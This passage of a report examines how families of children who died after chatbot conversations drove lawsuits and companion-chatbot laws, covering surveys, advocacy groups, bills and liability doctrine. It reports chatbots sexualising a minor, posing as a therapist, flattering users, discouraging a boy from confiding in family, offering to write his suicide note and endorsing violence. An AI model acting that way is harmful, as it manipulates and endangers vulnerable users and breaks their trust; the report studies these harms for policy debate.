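# How parents and teenagers have shaped the rules on companion chatbots

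## Companion chatbots and the families who went public

Companion chatbots are AI systems that answer in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. People use them as friends, romantic partners, characters in a shared story or stand-ins for a therapist. Since 2024, American families whose children died or came to harm after long exchanges with chatbots have sued the makers, testified to legislators and pressed for new rules. By September 2026, at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children, had reached American courts, according to a review of legal records for NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

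### Where a companion begins

The legal definition of a companion chatbot varies by state, but legislators elsewhere have borrowed heavily from SB 243, a 2025 California law. The California definition covers an AI system that adapts its answers to the user, sounds human and can meet the user's "social needs", for example by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship across conversations. The text appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill. The law exempts customer-service bots, workplace tools, video-game characters and standalone voice devices. Its duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users.

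Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are clearly companion chatbots. Their makers offer them for friendship, romance, mentoring or role-play, and users can usually shape a bot's looks and personality. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are AI assistants sold for many uses, from drafting emails to explaining chemistry.

In practice, companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots overlap. California's test depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it is advertised. The committee's staff concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots because they write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be very flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has likened ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and said it can "act like a friend".

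Late in 2025, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI, according to Pew Research Center figures in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. A law that covers only dedicated companion apps therefore misses most of the teenagers who talk to chatbots. NPR found that the wording of some state laws passed in 2026 exempts most of the popular products.

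### How many teenagers use them

The newest American figures, which are also among the broadest, come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, published on 27 October 2026. It found that 77% of teenagers had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. More than a third of nine-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. But the question combined chatbots and companions, so a boy who asks ChatGPT about football counts the same as one who confides in it every night.

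Most American teenagers have used chatbots, but fewer use them for company or comfort. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% had used chatbots, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed. Only 5% of the whole group would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. Results abroad are similar. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of the 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion.

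A much higher number circulates in politics. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, told senators that three in four teenagers were already using AI companions. The number comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which found that 72% of teenagers had used one at least once and 52% were regular users. Its definition let teenagers count ChatGPT or Claude if they used them "as companions", and left them to judge what that meant. This is reasonable because the products overlap, but the result doesn't show how many children have a relationship with a chatbot. I read the surveys together as suggesting that somewhere between one in eight and one in three young Americans have turned to a chatbot for company or emotional support.

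It is still unclear whether the chatbots do harm. In the Common Sense Media census, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used AI, but the researchers note that this may be because lonely children seek AI out. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that preliminary data suggest the link runs both ways.

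In the census, 17% of young chatbot users had seen something they felt was wrong for their age. Only a third of those told a trusted adult, so parents often don't know about it.

### Three deaths

Juliana Montoya (Juliana Peralta in legislative papers) was the first of the three children to die, though her family was the last to go public. She started talking to Character.AI bots in 2023, when she was 13, and died by suicide in Colorado that November. Police analysed her phone, and NPR reports that the chat logs showed bots introducing sexual content she had not invited. At first she answered that she didn't know, or that she would like it to stop; later she reciprocated. She then confided in another bot about severe mental health problems. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, believes the problems grew out of shame over the earlier exchanges.

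Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversation with Character.AI bots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the record of a September 2025 hearing, includes testimony from his mother, Megan Garcia, who is a lawyer. She said the bots engaged him in sexual role-play and posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist. When he wrote of suicidal thoughts, she said, no bot told him that it was a machine and that he should talk to a person. Her lawyers have seen other messages from his last minutes, but she has not, because the company claims they are trade secrets.

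Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. About a week later, his parents, Matthew and Maria, got into his phone, expecting to find bullying. They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025) describes months of conversations in which ChatGPT went from helping with homework to being a confidant, discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress, and offered to write his suicide note. According to the testimony, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

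Transcripts are unusually good evidence, because in most disputes over whether a technology harmed a child, nobody has a word-for-word record. But the public has mostly read passages that the families and their lawyers selected, and a transcript can't show what a distressed child would have done without the chatbot. No jury weighed the first two cases, because Character.AI settled with both families in January 2026. The Raines' suit against OpenAI was still open that September.

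### What the families object to

Their complaints are more about the chatbots' design than about single bad replies. One feature they criticize is memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. Garcia (2025) argued in her written testimony that it "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Raine's example is a message in which ChatGPT contrasted itself with Adam's brother, who it said had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see.

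Character.AI users role-play with invented personas, and a persona stays in character as a lover or a therapist even when a child needs it to step out of the story. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said bots had told her autistic son that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

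Chatbots also tend to agree with and praise their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. It arises largely in training, because developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers and people tend to like agreement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users also trusted the sycophantic systems more and wanted to keep using them, so a company that reduces sycophancy may lose engagement.

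The last complaint is that the conversation has no natural end, because a chatbot is available at any hour and, unlike a friend, doesn't get tired or have school in the morning. Raine told senators that ChatGPT showed Adam hotline details and then carried on with the same conversation.

Memory and constant availability are also features that many users value. The committee's staff quote research in which people describe comfort, freedom from judgement and company during illness or loss, often alongside human friendships. A rule that switches off memory for every child would take it away from the children it helps, so the design question is harder than it appears from the testimony.

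### The organisations around the families

The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that already represented families suing social media companies, brought Garcia's case with the Tech Justice Law Project. The project presented the suit as a case about deceptive design, and its director, Meetali Jain, said that "the platform itself is the predator". Lawyers in these cases also obtain the records and make the chats available to reporters through their complaints.

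Torney told the Senate that Common Sense Media rates products, educates families and advocates. The organisation tested chatbots with Stanford Medicine through accounts registered to teenagers, and it runs the surveys above. It also sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. It supplies much of the data and also lobbies on it, which is a reason to compare its figures with Pew's.

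Mothers Against Media Addiction, which organises parents, in 2026 backed SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. ParentsTogether, a national parents' organisation, campaigns on children's online safety more widely. Encode, a group founded by young people, supported SB 1119 but asked legislators to strengthen it. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, is a model bill that treats chatbots as products. Consumer and survivor groups in several states have endorsed it.

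The Raines co-founded the Adam Raine Foundation, and Garcia founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which raises awareness of chatbot dangers, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

### From a family to a rule

Going public usually starts with a lawsuit, which puts a family's private loss on the public record and draws in other families. Jane Doe told senators that learning about Garcia gave her the courage to sue. A lawsuit can also prompt a company to act before any judge rules. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines filed their suit.

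Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, told a September 2025 Senate hearing that child safety online had united the most conservative and most liberal members of his committee because families had described their tragedies to them. Two days later the hearing's Republican chair, Senator Josh Hawley, demanded chatbot records from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened its own inquiry into seven chatbot providers just before the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

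Officials who never meet the family learn of its case through the press, and families go back to the press when legislators are considering a bill. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026) shows the Raines doing so in August 2026.

Some parents go straight to legislators, as Cynthia Montoya did in Colorado to help design a bill. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, said the issue hit close to home after Adam Raine's death, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. Padilla had introduced the bill before Adam died, so the death may have added urgency but can't have prompted it.

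In California, campaigners who gather enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing, jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors halted it. Legislators then built on its framework in SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023.

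### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Juliana Montoya dies in Colorado, aged 13.
- February 2024: Sewell Setzer III dies in Florida, aged 14.
- October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google.
- April 2025: Adam Raine dies in California, aged 16.
- May 2025: a federal judge declines to dismiss Garcia's suit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*.
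- August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI.
- September 2025: Garcia, Matthew Raine and Jane Doe testify to a Senate subcommittee.
- October 2025: California enacts SB 243, and Character.AI announces a ban on users under 18.
- January 2026: Character.AI and Google settle with families, and Kentucky becomes the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.
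- June 2026: the number of states with chatbot laws reaches 11, by the count of Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*.
- October 2026: Character.AI files for bankruptcy, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) records.

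## Four views of rules that begin with a family's loss

Most critics of the families' campaign agree that children need some protection. Alex Ambrose, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, opposes much of what the families want, but said in a statement from ITIF (2026) that Congress "is right to take children's chatbot safety seriously". The dispute is over who should shape the rules and how far the rules should reach. Four views recur, and some people hold more than one.

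### Families should lead

People who hold this view start with the difficulty of getting evidence. A regulator can test a car seat's safety by buying one and crashing it. But the conversations that worry these families ran for months between one child and one chatbot, and the only copies were in the child's account and on the company's servers. Matthew Raine told senators that his family found out "by chance". He believes OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's messages for self-harm, and he testified that the company doesn't alert parents or the authorities in such cases.

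Families also say that companies use contract terms to keep the evidence private. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI forced her case into arbitration, a private alternative to court, by citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The contract limited the company's liability to $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hawley had invited the companies to the hearing and had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone. No company representative testified.

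Families can also persuade politicians who agree on little else. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in April 2026, parents wrote to the leaders of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees asking for strict safeguards. That week the Judiciary Committee took up the GUARD Act, Hawley's bipartisan bill to bar minors from companion chatbots. The committee passed it unanimously, and Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits the vote to testimony from families. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, wants to give families an even bigger role. He thinks the quickest remedy is to give victims "a day in court", and his AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI companies over harms their systems cause.

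The case also rests on the claim that companies have had their chance to fix this themselves. When Adam began using ChatGPT, it had no parental controls. OpenAI added some after the family sued, and a *Washington Post* columnist bypassed them in minutes. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Raine (2025) rejects the idea that a public awareness campaign could solve the problem. He finds it "offensive" to shift responsibility to parents for a product whose design endangers its users. He asks Congress to be "the backstop where corporate responsibility has failed" by requiring safety testing and imposing real penalties.

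Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, makes this argument more generally. It reports that AI companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that a careful company can't protect a teenager who moves to a laxer app. The group wants Congress to require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, known as a duty of care, and to publish the results of safety evaluations for minors. Bankruptcy doesn't solve the problem either. Character.AI's technology will probably remain in use, because Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to it at $20 million.

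Soon after the Raines sued, Senator Padilla used Adam's case to argue to fellow legislators that SB 243 had to keep covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. In his letter (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025), he quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions" and concludes that Big Tech can't police itself. This is the best example of a family's evidence bearing directly on a law's wording. If a chatbot used for homework can become a confidant, a definition based on how companies market their products will miss it.

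Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064 and worked with Padilla on the 2026 bills, said that what happened to Adam "is not an edge case; it is a warning". *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes her and reports that Maria Raine testified for the bills.

The transcripts support Bauer-Kahan's claim the least. They show that a very widely used product can fail a child badly, but not how often it does. Raine told senators that Altman had estimated that 1,500 people a week may discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. That number counts everyone in this group who talked to the chatbot, which may have harmed some of them, comforted others and made no difference to many. Still, the families don't need to know how often the chatbot causes harm to make their case. Garcia compared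 chatbots to unsafe toys, and regulators don't usually wait for a population study before they act on a toy that has killed several children.

### Rules written after tragedies reach too far

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides have made the need for regulation clear. But Ambrose objects that legislators, who had introduced nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026, have copied measures that already work badly for social media.

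One target is the duty of care, because "harm" has no settled meaning and a company can't tell in advance what a court will count as harm. The safest response is to block more than the law requires, and Ambrose expects this to hurt teenagers looking for help with depression, eating disorders or questions about sexuality, among others.

Definitions are another problem. The original version of the CHAT Act, a Senate bill meant for AI companions, would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and even Apple's Siri. The sponsor's second version sorts chatbots into tiers, a change Ambrose welcomes.

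On this view, bans are worse because they remove something some children need. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and points to shortages of mental-health professionals that affect more than 122 million Americans. A ban for minors also requires every adult to prove their age, by showing identification or letting software estimate it.

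Under ITIF's alternative, a parent would set a "child flag" once on the device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. The company would learn only that the user is a child. Ambrose also supports crisis protocols, which require a chatbot to refer a user who talks about suicide to a helpline or similar service, and favours involving licensed therapists in the design of mental-health bots, as a Utah law does.

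Trade associations made a more technical argument against AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging disordered eating or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a language model can foreseeably produce almost anything. Weight-loss tips that help most users could reinforce another's eating disorder, and the chatbot couldn't identify that user unless the child mentioned the disorder. A chatbot required to put accuracy ahead of validation might also have to answer coldly when a child asked whether a sick parent would die. The opponents said the only safe way to comply would be to shut out everyone under 18.

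Newsom agreed with that conclusion. In his message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he calls the interactions at issue "abhorrent" but warns that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, who he thinks need to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the next year.

The trade associations' point about capability seems right to me as a matter of drafting, because no general-purpose model can pass a test of what it could conceivably do. But this is an objection to the test, not to the bill's aim. A law can instead test whether a company took reasonable measures to prevent the harm, as the California statute of 2026 does.

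The families' evidence casts doubt on ITIF's own proposals. The child flag and parental controls depend on parents knowing which product is risky, but the Raines thought ChatGPT was a study tool. Jane Doe already used screen-time limits and parental controls. Ambrose also puts ChatGPT among the chatbots that "do not simulate relationships", which is hard to reconcile with a transcript in which ChatGPT tells a boy that it is still his friend.

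The sycophancy argument is weaker still. Ambrose argues that because users prefer flattering chatbots, banning flattery would take away what people come for. But the same preference also gives companies a reason not to fix the flattery themselves.

Some opponents have no product to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined industry groups in opposing SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* suggests that some of the new proposals are misdirected or duplicate existing law. Families are already bringing wrongful-death claims over defective products, it notes, but the courts will decide how much that existing law can do.

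*From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein's (2026) policy brief for the Brookings Institution, answers the complaint about bans by calling them recalls. Like product recalls, the proposed bans are limited: they restrict children's use of bots designed to simulate human company and leave most other AI bots alone. The brief also argues that a company that makes its companion bot less engaging will lose users to rivals that don't, so each has a reason not to go first. A recall holds all of them to the same minimum standard.

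This works well for Character.AI or Replika, where companionship is the product, but less well for ChatGPT, where one child uses the same model for companionship and another for help with chemistry. Bernstein's recall would clearly cover companion products but would not settle harder cases like ChatGPT.

### Families supply the story and companies supply the text

Some of the sharpest critics of chatbot laws want stricter ones. NPR found that consumer advocates regard SB 243 as friendly to industry, even though Padilla wrote it and Garcia testified for it. Their concern goes beyond California, because other states have copied the law.

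A grieving parent can persuade legislators that they must act. The law's effect then depends on definitions and enforcement clauses that rarely come up at an emotional hearing, and companies pay people to work on those clauses full time. So a bill can pass because of a child's story even though its wording leaves out the products most children use.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* shows how much can depend on a few words in a bill. Hawaii's bill applies its disclosure rules for children only where a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Arizona's covers only "an account holder who is a minor", but many people use free chatbots without an account. Under Arizona's wording, a company could be fairly sure that it was serving a 12-year-old and not have to follow any extra rules for that child, which critics call a "technical loophole". Chamber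 of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objects to these provisions, on different grounds, so the whole industry did not necessarily want every loophole.

Bereaved parents have acted on this view. In *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, the newsletter writer slowtechrevolution describes going to the Colorado Capitol to testify against a chatbot safety bill. Two mothers, Cynthia Montoya and Lori Schott, also testified. Schott's daughter Annalee died by suicide at 18 after, the writer says, social media exposed her to harmful content. The writer calls the bill "worse than doing nothing". This strong claim makes sense if a weak law lets legislators treat the matter as closed, or if other states copy it as they copied SB 243.

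The ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed met the same suspicion, and the coalition against it included technology policy organisations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) had blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". It is understandable that an organisation that had just lost its strongest bill might try a deal, and that families who were suing chatbot companies might distrust it.

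Both sides can cite Adam's Law, the California chatbot statute that Newsom signed in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI negotiated with the law's authors and that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part. Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. That is a weak reason if it rests only on a company's stated age limit, since many children ignore such limits.

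OpenAI describes its role as explaining to policymakers how current models work. Legislators need that explanation, and the companies have the knowledge to give it. The law did not simply give the companies what they wanted, though. Forlini reports that it makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and emotionally manipulative replies. The industry coalition had fought a stricter rule on flattery in AB 1064. A year before the signing, OpenAI was still arguing against any state-level AI laws. Its support for this one could mean that the families had made opposition too damaging, or that the text had become easy to accept, and probably some of both.

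### Visible harms to children crowd out other risks

Fewer people openly hold this view, and most of them hold only part of it. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association sat beside the three parents at the 2025 Senate hearing and tried to widen the discussion, which he noted was mostly about teenagers. He asked senators to think about chatbots inside toys for infants and toddlers, who need close bonds with adults to learn language and regulate stress. None of the parents had come to talk about such toys. He also raised sexual deepfakes and the companies' use of children's private data.

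Lisa Jarvis's column *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do* (2025), written in the week of that hearing, calls for action on self-harm and on "the subtler ways" that AI companions could affect children's development. Lawsuits won't include a child who slowly gets worse at handling disagreement because the chatbot never disagrees.

A debate about children can also leave out adults. EPIC argues that chatbots can do devastating harm to people of any age, and it wrote its model bill to protect everyone. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide at 36, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot formed a relationship with him and encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google has said that Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline and that AI models are not perfect.

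The stronger claim is that attention to these deaths leaves less for other AI risks. Legislators have limited time, and hearings need witnesses. Less visible harms are spread thinly, hard to trace to AI or still to come, so they have no identifiable victim who could testify. A job applicant whom an automated system ranked last may never find out, and nobody can speak for the victims of an AI-assisted attack that hasn't happened. If legislators focus on harms that have witnesses, these other risks will get less legislation than their size would justify.

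I find the part about witnesses convincing. The argument that concern about one AI harm takes away from concern about others assumes that the total is fixed, and several people in the debate think the opposite. IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, a report from a privacy professionals' association, describes growing common ground between advocates for children's online safety and people who work on AI safety. The parents' demands help explain this. Jane Doe asked for safety testing and third-party certification before companies release AI products to children, and Raine wants Congress to require the testing that he says OpenAI skipped for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Neither testing nor certification is specific to companionship or suicide, and an agency that could check a model for one danger before release would find it easier to check for others.

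Lawsuits may have a similar effect. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that cases like the Gavalas family's could push Congress towards federal safety standards, if only to stop states and judges from setting their own. On 12 November 2026 Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety, went much further. It joined Public Citizen and two other organisations in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and one other company to stop them developing advanced systems that, the plaintiffs say, spread the means to make bioweapons and launch cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names the four plaintiffs, which ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes as online safety and consumer groups.

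So at least one children's group has extended its campaign to catastrophic risk, but it is much less clear that legislators will follow. A group can decide to file a suit within weeks, whereas the chatbot laws passed so far are mostly limited to chatbots.

### Where the views part

The four views lead to different expectations about what has happened since 2024, so the record can settle some of the disagreement.

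- Did advocacy cause the changes? Timing alone can't answer this. Garcia testified for SB 243 on 8 April and 8 July 2025 and for AB 1064 on 29 April, according to CalMatters' *Megan Garcia*, a record of her appearances before California legislators. Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other, so her testimony can't by itself explain either outcome. Better evidence would be a change that a company or legislature had resisted until a family went public, in roughly the form the family asked for.

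- Did it improve the text? One test is whether a law's provisions address the failures in the transcripts, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* takes this approach when it compares two Senate bills with the court record. A harder test is whether the provisions reduce harm across the population, and the science isn't there yet. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found little evidence of a general causal link between design features and emotional harm, although more and more studies find a correlation. People who want to wait for that evidence and people who don't can read the same report and both feel vindicated.

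- Who shaped the final wording? Public testimony is easy to find and private negotiation isn't, so a simple count of appearances will overstate the families' influence. Successive drafts are more useful. They show which clauses disappeared or narrowed, and sometimes letters or public records show who asked for it.

- Does it crowd out other risks? If attention is a fixed stock, legislatures that passed chatbot laws should have done less about other AI harms than similar legislatures that didn't. If child safety opens the way, they should have done more, and tools such as incident reporting and independent audits should spread from chatbot laws to laws on other systems. Most of these laws are under two years old, which is early to look for either pattern.

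## What the lawsuits have changed

Lawsuits have become more frequent since Megan Garcia sued. Plaintiffs filed thirteen complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Added to NPR's September count, these bring the total to at least 88, although one of the thirteen is mostly about the collection of children's data. None of the best-known cases has reached a jury. Judges have ruled on whether families may sue over a chatbot, but not on whether a chatbot caused a death.

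### From a death to a defective product

A wrongful-death claim lets close relatives sue for their own loss when someone else's wrongdoing causes a death. Parents often add the claims their child could have brought if he had lived. Either way, they have to prove the wrongdoing, and most of these families allege negligence, a defective product, or both.

To win a negligence claim, a family has to show that the company owed users reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the company is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the company was. This rule helps families a great deal, because the evidence about a company's care is mostly in its own files.

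Garcia argued for both, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. In the same article, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues against strict liability. He thinks courts see the injury but miss the benefits spread across everyone else, so strict liability would discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. His worry is fair, but it applies less in California, where most of the OpenAI cases are. One of the state's tests for a defective design weighs the design's risks against its benefits, so the company can show the jury the benefits.

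Under California's other test, a product must be as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. It suits their case because few parents would expect a homework tool to offer to write a suicide note.

The Raines also argue that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to end conversations about self-harm. I find this one of their better points, because it shifts the argument from what is technically possible to what the company chose to do. It isn't conclusive, because refusing to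 reproduce a song is easier than deciding how to answer a distressed teenager, and abruptly ending the conversation could also do harm.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, in which the family says the company knew, or should have known, about a danger that users couldn't see, but didn't warn them. Internal documents matter most for this claim. Fortune (2025) reports that seven suits filed together in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. If the plaintiffs can produce those warnings, they will also have strong evidence of negligence.

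The last step, proving causation, is probably the hardest. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier actions. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant could have foreseen the suicide. Many of the people who died had been unwell before they confided in a chatbot, so a defence lawyer will argue that they might have died anyway.

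### Why plaintiffs avoid suing over words

Families have sued before over songs, films and video games they blamed for a death, and American courts have mostly dismissed those cases. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and awarding damages for speech counts as restricting it. So lawyers for the chatbot families say their cases are about a machine's design.

In a November 2025 petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project blame users' dependency on the same features that the families criticise, such as memory, sycophancy and constant availability. A family can object to one of these features without asking a judge to rule on any particular message.

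In its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, quoted in the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI compared the case to the failed suits over music, movies and games. It said Garcia was alleging harm from speech and that the public has a right to receive that speech. It also argued that product liability law doesn't cover a service, or "intangible content and ideas".

The comparison with a film has some merit, because a chatbot's memory and constant availability don't hurt anyone until it says something, and the passages that shock legislators are all words. But a film-maker decides what the film says, and every viewer sees the same one. Nobody at Character.AI or OpenAI composed the messages that Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine read, and the companies wouldn't want to claim them as their opinions. The companies did decide how to train the system, what it should remember and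 when it should stop. I think those decisions look more like engineering than expression, though a judge might disagree when it comes to a chatbot's tone of voice.

### Section 230

The companies' other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over what another user posted.

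Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's operator depends on who provided the information. The operator can't easily say that someone else did, because its own system writes the reply. It can point out that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts, but accepting that argument would extend the law far beyond message boards. Neither of the core arguments in Character.AI's motion was about Section 230, and I suspect the company's lawyers also had doubts about that defense.

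Section 230 is harder for plaintiffs to overcome in social media cases, where users supply the content, but some have done so. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles California's coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles, ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred young users' negligence claims. When Meta raised Section 230 again in the case of K.G.M., a young woman, Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026) described this as re-litigating questions she had already decided. If Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims about how it designed a feed of other people's posts, it is unlikely to protect a company whose product wrote the messages.

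Kuhl's 2023 ruling also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that social media platforms are "products" under product liability law, but their case went ahead on negligence. The families suing over chatbots could therefore lose the same argument and still get to trial, though they would have more to prove.

### What Garcia's case decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on Character.AI's motion and let most of Garcia's claims continue. She agreed that courts don't usually treat ideas and words as products. But she held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Google also stayed in the case.

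On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found the company's explanation inadequate but left it free to try again with more evidence, so some press reports went too far in saying she had ruled that AI output isn't speech. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' own right to receive speech.

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true. So Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, whether anyone at the company had been careless, or whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Other courts can cite her reasoning but don't have to follow it, because she is a trial judge. Even so, this was the first time a company had tried the free speech defence in a chatbot death case, and the defence had not ended the case. Other families' lawyers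 could now tell clients that a suit would probably survive long enough for them to obtain the company's documents.

Garcia's suit didn't go to trial. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented all five families. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

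The terms are confidential. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Nolan also reports that Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and that in 2024 Google rehired both and licensed some of the technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The families' lawyers argued that this made Google responsible for the technology. Because these five cases were settled, no court will decide in them how far responsibility extends to a large company that backs a smaller one.

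### The cases against OpenAI

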